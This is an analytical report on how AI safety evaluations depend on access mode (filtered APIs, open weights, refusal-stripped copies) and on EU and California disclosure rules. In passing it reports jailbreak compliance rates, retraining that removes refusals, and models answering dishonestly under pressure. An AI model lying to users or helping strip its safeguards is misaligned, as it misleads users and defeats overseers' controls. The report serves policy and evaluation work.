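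| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe by API and as open weights | May be safe to deploy, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe through a restricted API; keep the weights closed | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

They tried this on four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused them.

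To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like those of a real attacker. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and an AI grader judged the answers.

| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
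| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, sets illustrative limits of 60% for ability and 20% for compliance. By those limits, o1 might be suitable for an API but not for open release, GPT-4o would need better safeguards first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open weights. If the limit for ability were 80%, all four might be suitable for deployment. Publishing only the ability scores would make o1 and GPT-4o look about equally risky, while publishing only the compliance rates would make o1 look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

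Bowen and colleagues say that this is a demonstration and that the limits are arbitrary. The numbers are also too small to be strong evidence. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests, or 13%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 5 to 27%, which includes the 20% limit. One set of chemistry questions is a very weak basis for releasing weights, since it leaves out biology, hacking and whatever an attacker could add by retraining.

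A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful for deciding which results carry over. The researchers retrained open Llama 3 models to be helpful with every request. Afterwards, the models refused much less often but answered the chemistry questions as accurately as before. This fits OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which the model also stopped refusing but kept its knowledge.

Bowen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a developer needs only one convincing reason to believe a model is safe, so there seems little point in measuring refusals if the model can't do anything dangerous. They reply that a weak safeguard on a harmless model is an early warning about the next model. The second is that a version built without refusals would be worth stealing. They think strict access controls can deal with this, which seems right for a company that already protects its most valuable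 weights, but less so for a small developer.

They also consider open release clearly unsafe whenever tests find dangerous abilities. A developer that judges releases by marginal risk would disagree if equally capable weights were already public.

Results with and without mitigations are not enough for a model with several access modes. Bowen and colleagues count both trained refusals and filters as mitigations, but only the refusals are included in the downloaded weights. A developer would need to report results for a version with neither, a version with the refusals alone, and the full hosted system. The version with refusals alone is closest to what most people who download the weights will use.

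### A filtered service compared with a bare model

Researchers can easily end up comparing a whole service with a bare set of weights. In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent the same 1,260 unsafe requests to two models for *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They reached a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini through its API, under an early-access programme for safety testers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own server with Ollama, using a version with 70 billion weights because larger ones didn't fit their hardware.

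The requests covered 14 subjects, from animal abuse to terrorism, and varied in writing style and method of persuasion. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%).

OpenAI's API rejected 565 of the requests (44.8%) with a message about a policy violation, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe. That makes sense for measuring the service, and they acknowledge that their result describes OpenAI's whole API rather than o3-mini alone. DeepSeek-R1 had no such filter, so it had to respond to every request.

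Without the filter, o3-mini's unsafe rate would have stayed at 1.2% if it had handled all 565 blocked requests safely, and risen to 46% if it had failed on all of them. To match DeepSeek's 151 unsafe answers, it would have had to fail on 136 of the blocked requests, or 24%. That seems unlikely, because it failed on only 2.2% of the 695 requests that got through. The blocked requests may have been harder to handle, but blatant requests are often the easiest for a model to recognise and refuse.

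Results for older OpenAI models also suggest that the filter doesn't explain the whole gap. In earlier tests on the same requests, without this blocking, the AI judge marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The comparable figure for DeepSeek-R1, before manual checking, was 161. So o3-mini was probably the safer model as well as part of the safer service, but the tenfold difference is between the services people would have used. A fairer comparison of the models would use only the 695 requests that both answered.

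Arrieta and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI would keep the filter when it released o3-mini to the public. If OpenAI removed it, the 1.2% figure would no longer apply to the hosted service either.

### How CAISI ran DeepSeek's models

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models several times, and its descriptions of the access mode have varied. In September 2025 it announced results for three of the models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI didn't specify in the announcement whether it used DeepSeek's API or ran the weights itself, or which safeguards the US models had.

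TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the weights ran locally. Another finding was that the models sometimes repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. If CAISI wasn't using DeepSeek's servers, a filter on them couldn't have caused this, so the tendency was probably in the weights, and people who download them will get it too. The 94% figure also applies to the weights without DeepSeek's hosted filters, if it had any.

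CAISI (2026) gave more detail in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for configuration errors. A specialist could infer that CAISI hadn't used DeepSeek's API, but CAISI doesn't say so explicitly.

The GLM-5.2 assessment, which uses DeepSeek's models for comparison, is much more explicit about how the models were run. CAISI states that it downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It didn't query either developer's API or any other host's, and it warns that tests of those APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It also says it chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

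According to the same document, CAISI tested refusals and jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than these US models did. As in the o3-mini study, the comparison is between hosted services with their filters and weights without the developer's filters.

CAISI's comparison is the right one for a company choosing between using GPT-5.5 through an API and running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A company choosing between OpenAI's API and Z.ai's would need a test of Z.ai's API, because any filters there could narrow the gap between the models. For someone willing to retrain GLM-5.2, CAISI's refusal rates indicate only a lower limit on what the model will help with, because CAISI tested prompts and didn't try to remove the refusals.

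## How do developers report one model with several access modes today?

A developer that offers one model in several ways must decide which version to test for each result and how many documents to publish. Anthropic and xAI have each published a single document for such a model and tested whichever version suited each question. Whether this works depends on how clearly they say which version they tested.

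### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one hosted model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but only vetted partners that defend important software can use Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model by training on its answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable passes these requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

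Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both versions, Mythos and Fable, in more than 300 pages. The obvious reason for having only one card is that the versions share weights, so many of the results would be the same for both. Anthropic says it tested Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what the public would experience, and that it notes throughout which version it used.

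For hacking, Anthropic published capability scores only for Mythos 5, with all safeguards off. It says these results matter most for its risk assessment and describe what Mythos users get. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

Fable's protection against hacking works in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On ExploitBench, this system flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and did not report Fable's scores.

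This inference is sensible but untested. The system took an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, to flag an attempt, so the stronger model could do some of the work before Opus took over. A full test of Fable might therefore give a slightly higher score than a test of Opus 4.8 alone.

The handling of a flagged request also depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers instead and the app tells the user so. Through the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason, though customers can choose to have another model answer it. Because the API default gives no help with a flagged request, the comparison with Opus 4.8 describes the apps better than the API.

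Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. Anyone who broke them would be using the same model as a Mythos customer, so the Mythos scores are the right ones for estimating the worst case. But to learn how Fable normally performs on hacking tasks, readers have to look up the Opus 4.8 system card.

The classifiers also affect legitimate users. Anthropic prioritized broad coverage to launch Fable sooner, and plans to make the classifiers more precise later. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, and the new model's science scores won't apply to that answer.

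Many of the biology results come from another version, an earlier snapshot with its trained refusals removed. Anthropic used it for expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel weapons. Anthropic didn't compare the two versions directly but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. If it's right, the bounding argument applies, and Fable's users shouldn't be able to get more dangerous help than testers got from the model without safeguards.

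That limit wouldn't hold for someone who stole the weights, because a thief could also retrain them. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

Anthropic ran its main tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, on Mythos. In its launch announcement, it argued that Fable's alignment would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The card describes Fable's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, because Opus answers some requests. It also has a section on tests of Fable with its safeguards on.

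Some of the protection depends on the system prompt. The new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this and other problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chatbot, and that it is working on a fix in the training of future models. Updating a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a counselling app built on the API with its own system prompt may still have the problem.

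It's also easy to mix up versions that share a card. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. It also rewrote its description of the safeguards on building advanced AI, because it had changed how those safeguards worked. The front of the card lists both changes with the date.

### The 5.1 versions

Anthropic took the same approach in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair compares access modes. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its responses to single requests and in longer conversations. API customers may therefore need to write similar instructions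 themselves.

The name Mythos 5.1 refers to more than one configuration. Anthropic describes the version it tested as having no safeguards, but the version it offers to customers has only some of them relaxed. Vetted life scientists can have the biology safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic plans to do the same for vetted security specialists. Any business with a Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1 and scans code for flaws. All these customers use the same weights with different protections, so a result labelled "Mythos 5.1" may describe a more permissive version than the one they have.

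For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again reports no results from its cyber capability tests, on the grounds that flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. But it now lets Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code, so Fable may well do better than Opus 4.8 at that task. The card has separate tests of what the safeguards cover, including vulnerability finding.

The information about snapshots is harder to follow. Anthropic begins its findings on catastrophic risks by saying that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without refusals. An earlier snapshot can be a good choice for this kind of test, but a reader who read only the first statement would attribute those scores to the wrong version.

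Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, less often, a risk report that covers all its models together. Someone assessing Fable 5.1 would need its system card, the risk report and the system card for Opus 4.8.

### Grok 4 Fast

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is only seven pages long. xAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and then added two protections to its API: filters that reject some kinds of harmful request, and a fixed safety prompt that comes before anything the customer writes. An API customer therefore never uses the model on its own.

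With the safety prompt, Grok 4 Fast answered almost none of the harmful test requests, even when the testers added jailbreaks. It complied with 8% of harmful requests that involved using tools, or 10% when it answered without reasoning first. xAI says the safety prompt greatly reduces the rate of harmful answers, but it doesn't publish the rate without the prompt or say whether the input filters were on during the tests, so readers can't tell how much of the near-perfect result comes from the model's training.

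The honesty results are more informative because xAI reports them with and without an added instruction to be truthful. On questions that put pressure on the model to lie, the instruction lowered the rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21%. When the model answered without reasoning first, the rate fell only from 63% to 54%.

xAI contradicts itself about whether customers get an instruction of this kind. In one passage it says that it has implemented one in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the system prompt it deployed has no explicit instruction to avoid deception. It also recommends that developers add one if truthfulness is especially important to them. The second statement is therefore probably correct, and 47% is the better guide to how the model behaves by default when it reasons.

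All the results come from a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast. xAI separates most of them by whether the model reasons first, but not by whether people use it through the API or on the social network X. xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so outsiders can see the instructions those versions get. To test for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of virology, xAI removed the safeguards and let the model reason.

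### Releases with a public and a restricted or downloadable version

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in a similar way to Fable and Mythos, with a public version and restricted access to its cyber capabilities. A cyber score for Astra therefore needs a label showing whether it came from the public version or from restricted access.

The developer of a downloadable model may also release a different version from the one that others have tested. In April 2025, the variant of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on a public chatbot leaderboard differed from the weights that Meta released, so people who downloaded the model couldn't rely on the leaderboard score for their copy. The leaderboard measured which answers people preferred rather than safety, but a refusal rate could be reported for the wrong version in the same way.

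Developers can also release the two versions at different times. Mistral opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and said it would release the weights on October 27. Anyone who tests the preview in those three weeks will need Mistral to confirm that the downloadable weights are the same before applying the results to them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is available through an API and as a download. In the assessments described earlier, Concordia AI tested it through an API, while CAISI ran the weights itself. But the two organisations used different tests and perhaps different versions, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the access mode.

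OpenAI's gpt-oss model card is more helpful in this respect because it has results for both the released weights and a copy that OpenAI retrained to be dangerous. No case in the table includes an on-device copy like those Apple, Google and Microsoft build into their products.

| Model | Documents | Version tested | Separate results by access mode? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One system card | Mythos for most risks, an earlier version without refusals for some biology tests, and Fable for some tests of behaviour | For some subjects | Cyber capability scores for Fable |
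| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One system card, plus a risk report on all Anthropic's models | Mostly the same approach | For some subjects, including the effect of claude.ai's system prompt | Scores for Fable 5.1 on the main cyber capability tests |
| Grok 4 Fast | One model card | A near-final version, without safeguards for tests of dangerous abilities | No, only with and without reasoning | Rate of harmful answers without the safety prompt |
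| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Two outside assessments | An API version with and without guardrails (Concordia AI); a copy on rented processors (CAISI) | Only by comparing the two assessments | The same tests on both access modes |

### What 500 model cards contain

Most downloadable models come with far less documentation than Anthropic's 300 pages. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. They found a model card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and safety-specific content for 376, but an acceptable use policy for only 106.

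Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words connected with 12 kinds of risk, and counted a card towards a category if it contained at least one of that category's words. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with 256, and harmful bias with 183.

These figures probably overstate how much the cards discuss risks. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the chemical and nuclear category, so a card that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities would count as discussing weapons. "Capabilities" also counts towards information security. A mention of a Python environment counts towards environmental impacts, and a mention of synthetic training data counts towards obscene and abusive content.

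The search can also miss safety information published elsewhere. If a short card links to a long safety report, for example, the words in the report presumably wouldn't count. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. That was reasonable, since someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads its card wouldn't learn about the policy.

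The researchers report that the cards' safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content without describing how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. They add that developers rarely state in a standard way whether they trained a model on another model's answers, so users can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

A model's popularity had almost no relationship with the number of safety words in its card (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards used more of these words, and Qwen's generally used fewer. A business that picks a popular model can't assume its developer has documented the risks well. The study didn't measure whether the results in a card came from the downloadable weights or from a hosted version.

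### Was the tested version the released one?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index with information on whether each company ran its final safety tests on the version it released and what outside testers could use. The table covers one model from each of eight companies. The middle column comes from the institute's entries on biological and chemical risks.

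| Company and model | Final tests on the released version? | What outside testers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Snapshots from before the release |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Early versions and final candidates, including some without refusals or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | A preview version with the filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | A version without refusals or filters |
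| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes | A version without refusals or filters |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not stated | Not mentioned |

"Not stated" means only that the Future of Life Institute recorded no statement on whether the company tested a different version. Some of the other answers are also hard to verify. The institute cites the companies' own survey replies for its claims about outside testing at xAI and Z.ai, and xAI didn't name its testers.

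The table's entry for GPT-5 is "yes", although Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's system card doesn't identify the snapshot behind the scores. Both findings can be correct, since OpenAI may have tested exactly what it released, but a customer can't check this without knowing which snapshot it tested. For Grok 4 Fast, a later model than the xAI model in the table, xAI's card mentions only a near-final version.

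Developers often give outside testers a version of a model that the public never gets. OpenAI gave testers access to GPT-5 at three levels: the ordinary API with its filters, the API with the filters off, and a version without trained refusals. If someone ran the same tests at every level and published the results separately, readers could distinguish the effect of the filters from that of the trained refusals.

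The index also treats each model as having only one released version. This works for a model that is available only through its developer's service. But Z.ai both hosts its models and publishes their weights, so a "yes" for GLM-4.6 doesn't show whether the company tested the hosted service, the published weights or both.

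## What do laws, codes and guidance require?

Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice tell regulators how they distribute a model. For the most advanced models, they also explain how the versions differ in risk. They don't have to write a separate report for each access mode, and they can keep much of this information from the public.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Its AI Office can request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act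 Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI cover. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

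Companies can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code has to demonstrate compliance another way and may get more requests for information. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Several of the answers for a model with more than one access mode are therefore interpretations rather than settled law.

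### What counts as one model

Under the European Commission's definition, a model remains the same model from its first large training run onward, whatever the developer later does to it, including quantization. A developer that compresses its hosted model for phones therefore still has one model to document, even though the two versions have different weights. A phone model trained from scratch would presumably be a separate model, even under the same brand name.

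The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, follows the same approach. One model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those that many people use. For a model with several access modes, the assessment would normally cover both the hosted service and the downloadable weights.

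According to the European Commission, a company that changes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

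Compressing a model takes a tiny fraction of that. A company that posts a 4-bit copy of someone else's model, as Unsloth did with Muse Glimmer, therefore probably doesn't have to document the copy under these rules, even if it refuses less often than the original.

Training a model to stop refusing also takes little computing power, but it could greatly increase the risk. Under the Commission's general principle, whoever does this would seem to become responsible for the new version, but under its computing test they would seem not to. The guidelines describe the test as indicative, so the Commission could depart from it. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the test's one-third figure as the specific condition.

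### Who receives the documentation form

Developers can record basic facts about a model in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form lists the ways people can get the model, such as an API, an app or firmware for a particular device, or an open-source repository. For each one, the developer gives the level of access, such as "weights-level" or "black-box" (users see only inputs and outputs).

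The form has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and *downstream providers*, companies that build the model into their own products. They don't all get the same information:

| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the public versions | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution channels | Yes, with the level of access | Yes, without the level of access |
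| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash or the address of the service | Yes, if available | No |
| Date of first release through any channel | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | No | Yes |

Authorities get the information only if the AI Office asks for it, and the office has to explain why it needs each item. Developers have to give downstream providers the information intended for them without being asked.

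Leaving out the level of access probably does little harm, since a company that builds on a model knows whether it has the weights. The missing hash matters more, because companies that download a model from a third-party site need it to check the file. Developers can still publish the hash.

The form also has no field for safety results, filters or numerical precision. Someone could complete it correctly for a model offered by API, on phones and as open weights without disclosing that the phone version runs at 4 bits or that only the API has an output filter.

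Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a downstream provider can ask the developer for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has to provide it within 14 days. A phone maker could reasonably argue that this includes the numerical precision at which the model ran when the developer measured refusals. However, the chapter doesn't mention precision, and the developer can withhold trade secrets.

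Developers must update the documentation when they release new versions and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. This could help an investigator work out when each version was available. The chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing any of the documentation.

### What regulators learn about the risks

The documentation form applies to all general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's safety chapter also requires a Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these extra requirements.

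Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the versions it offers or is about to offer, including how their safeguards and risks differ, and to provide the system prompt. Under Measure 7.3, the developer compares the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, and explains how test scores vary between versions and settings. Bowen and colleagues similarly called for results with and without mitigations. The AI Office also receives at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it can check for itself what the model did.

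A report like this for Grok 4 Fast, for example, would probably have to include the missing results without the safety prompt.

Developers may combine several models in one report if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others. Claude Fable 5 looks like a good candidate for a combined report, because an older model answers some of the requests people send to it.

Several of the chapter's general rules affect open weights differently, although it has no separate rules for them. Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategy and the ease of removing a model's guardrails as possible sources of risk. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, and mentions fine-tuning attacks. A filter on the developer's server can't meet that requirement for weights that people run elsewhere.

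Appendix 3 says that in testing, the developer has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers it is worried about could. Attackers who can download the weights can retrain them, so the natural reading is that the developer should try this first, in a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's. However, the appendix gives fine-tuning only as an example method, and a developer might argue that its model is too weak for retraining to matter.

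Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has to protect them from theft. It still has to monitor the model after release, but it can't log what people do with their own copies. The chapter's suggestions include watching public forums, software repositories and known malware.

In July 2026, the AI Office told the Code's signatories that this monitoring can include studying how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A developer with a large API and a popular download would have good data about use of the API and very little about use of the download. If it relied on the API data alone, it could easily underestimate misuse, because people who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to use the download.

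### A model sold by API, with the weights published three weeks later

Suppose a developer starts selling a model in the EU through an API and publishes the weights three weeks later, the timetable Mistral announced for Large 4. The example applies to any model, whether or not Large 4 itself poses systemic risk in the legal sense.

The AI Act's main duties begin when a developer *places a model on the market*, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission lists an API, a download and a mobile app among the ways to do this, so the API launch starts the duties. Publishing the weights later probably isn't a second placing on the market, because the Commission considers them the same model and the definition covers only the first time. This is an interpretation, since none of the Commission's examples covers a model released one way and then another.

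If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, the developer has to update its documentation when it releases the weights, unless the open-source exemption applies by then. At least the distribution channels and the licence will have changed, and perhaps the hardware users need. The release date on the form stays the same because it records only the first release through any channel, so a reader could see that the weights are available but not when they became available.

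If the model does pose systemic risk, whether publishing the weights requires an update depends on what the developer wrote in its first Model Report. Measure 7.1 includes versions that will become available later, so a developer that already plans to publish the weights should cover them in that first report. If it tested a retrained copy before the API launch and found the worst case tolerable, its justification for the release would hold for both the API and the open weights, and publication alone shouldn't require an update.

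Suppose the report covers only the API and relies on its filters and account bans. Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. If the developer publishes the weights, that case can no longer rely on the filters and bans. The measure's examples include material changes in how people use the model and in its *affordances* (roughly, what its set-up and surroundings make possible), though not publication itself. The developer would very likely have to update the report.

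The developer would probably have to finish the update before it publishes the weights. Measure 7.6 sets this deadline for "a deliberate change to a model" that the developer then makes available. Publication probably counts as such a change even though the weights stay the same, because the chapter treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model, and companies that sign it agree to interpret it in light of its purpose. This reading is also supported by Measure 4.2, which allows a developer to make a model available only if it has found the risks acceptable.

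For most risks, the chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for evaluators to design, run and analyse their tests, but the three-week schedule contains only 15. A developer that starts to assess the open-weight version on the day of the API launch would have to delay releasing the weights or do less testing than the chapter considers suitable.

The AI Office may also see the results late. A developer must provide its first report by the time the model reaches the market, but it may take up to 15 business days longer if it submits an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the different versions. The full report on the API version could therefore arrive on the day the weights are released.

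An updated report is due at the AI Office within five business days after the developer approves it internally. The chapter doesn't require the office's approval before release, so the developer could publish the weights the day it finishes the update and send the report the following week. If the office then objected, it would be too late to recall the weights.

### Could the developer use the API version as a safe reference?

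The safety chapter allows a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. A developer might hope to use this process for its open weights, because they would score the same as the API version on any capability test.

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's chapter requires more than equal scores. The developer must also show that it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen and knows of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Weights that anyone can retrain would usually meet neither condition if the API version depended on filters. They might meet both if the first assessment had assumed that every safeguard would fail.

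Another developer's open model would be difficult to use as the reference. The company would need enough information to carry out a full risk assessment of that model, and downloading the weights may not provide this. The model must also have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have completed the full process and have a Model Report with the AI Office.

Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office wants companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This could limit arguments from marginal risk like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss. A developer could probably still compare its model with existing ones as part of a wider assessment, since the chapter recommends looking at what other models on the market can do.

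### Does the open-source exemption apply if the model is also sold?

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation for authorities or the information for downstream providers. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to a model with systemic risk, even if its weights are free to everyone. For other models, the European Commission sets three conditions for exemption. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.

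During the first three weeks in the example, the developer doesn't qualify, because the weights aren't public and people can use the model only by paying. Afterwards, the answer depends on how it makes money:

| Arrangement | Does it rule out the exemption? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People can use the model only on the developer's paid or advertising-funded platform | Yes | Commission's example |
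| Free for academics, paid for businesses | Yes | Commission's example |
| Users need a further licence once they exceed a set number of monthly users | Yes | Commission's example |
| Users must buy support to get the model | Yes | Commission's example |
| Free weights, with optional paid support or a premium version | No | Commission's example |
| Free weights, with a paid API for the same model | Probably not | Interpretation |

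In the example, the developer offers a paid API and also lets anyone download the weights for free. The Commission allows paid services alongside a free model as long as the services are optional and the model stays free to use. The paid API seems to fit, since people can download the weights instead. The Commission objects to models that the developer offers *exclusively* through its own paid platform.

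The exemption is harder to apply when the hosted version is better than the free one. The Commission accepts premium versions with advanced features or additional tools, which would cover an API that adds web search. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if the developer keeps training the hosted model and doesn't publish the new weights. By the Commission's broad definition this is still the same model, but its latest weights are not public. The exemption is meant to spare developers paperwork for models that people can inspect themselves, so a cautious developer would keep documenting the closed version.

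Even where the exemption applies, it may save the developer little work. The developer in the example needed the full documentation for the API launch, so the exemption only spares it from keeping the documents current. Others could lose more than the developer gains. A small company that builds on the model loses its right to the developer's documentation and has to rely on the public information about use, which must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, but doesn't have to include refusal rates or the effects of compression.

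### California's SB 53 and other state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Both an API and a public download fit this definition. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not.

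A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report includes basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. A developer can put all of this in a system card.

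In the example, SB 53 requires a report for the API launch. Publishing the weights three weeks later is also deployment, but the law's literal wording suggests that it doesn't require a second report, because the model is no longer new and the developer hasn't modified it. Someone could argue that removing the filters is a substantial modification, but this is harder to argue than in the EU, because SB 53 covers versions of the model and doesn't mention differences in their safeguards.

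The law leaves part of this decision to the developer. Each large company must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and it could choose to count a change of access mode. The framework must also cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, so releasing the weights should at least prompt an internal review. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it justified the API launch by pointing to its filters, it would be unwise to leave that explanation online as its only account of the open weights.

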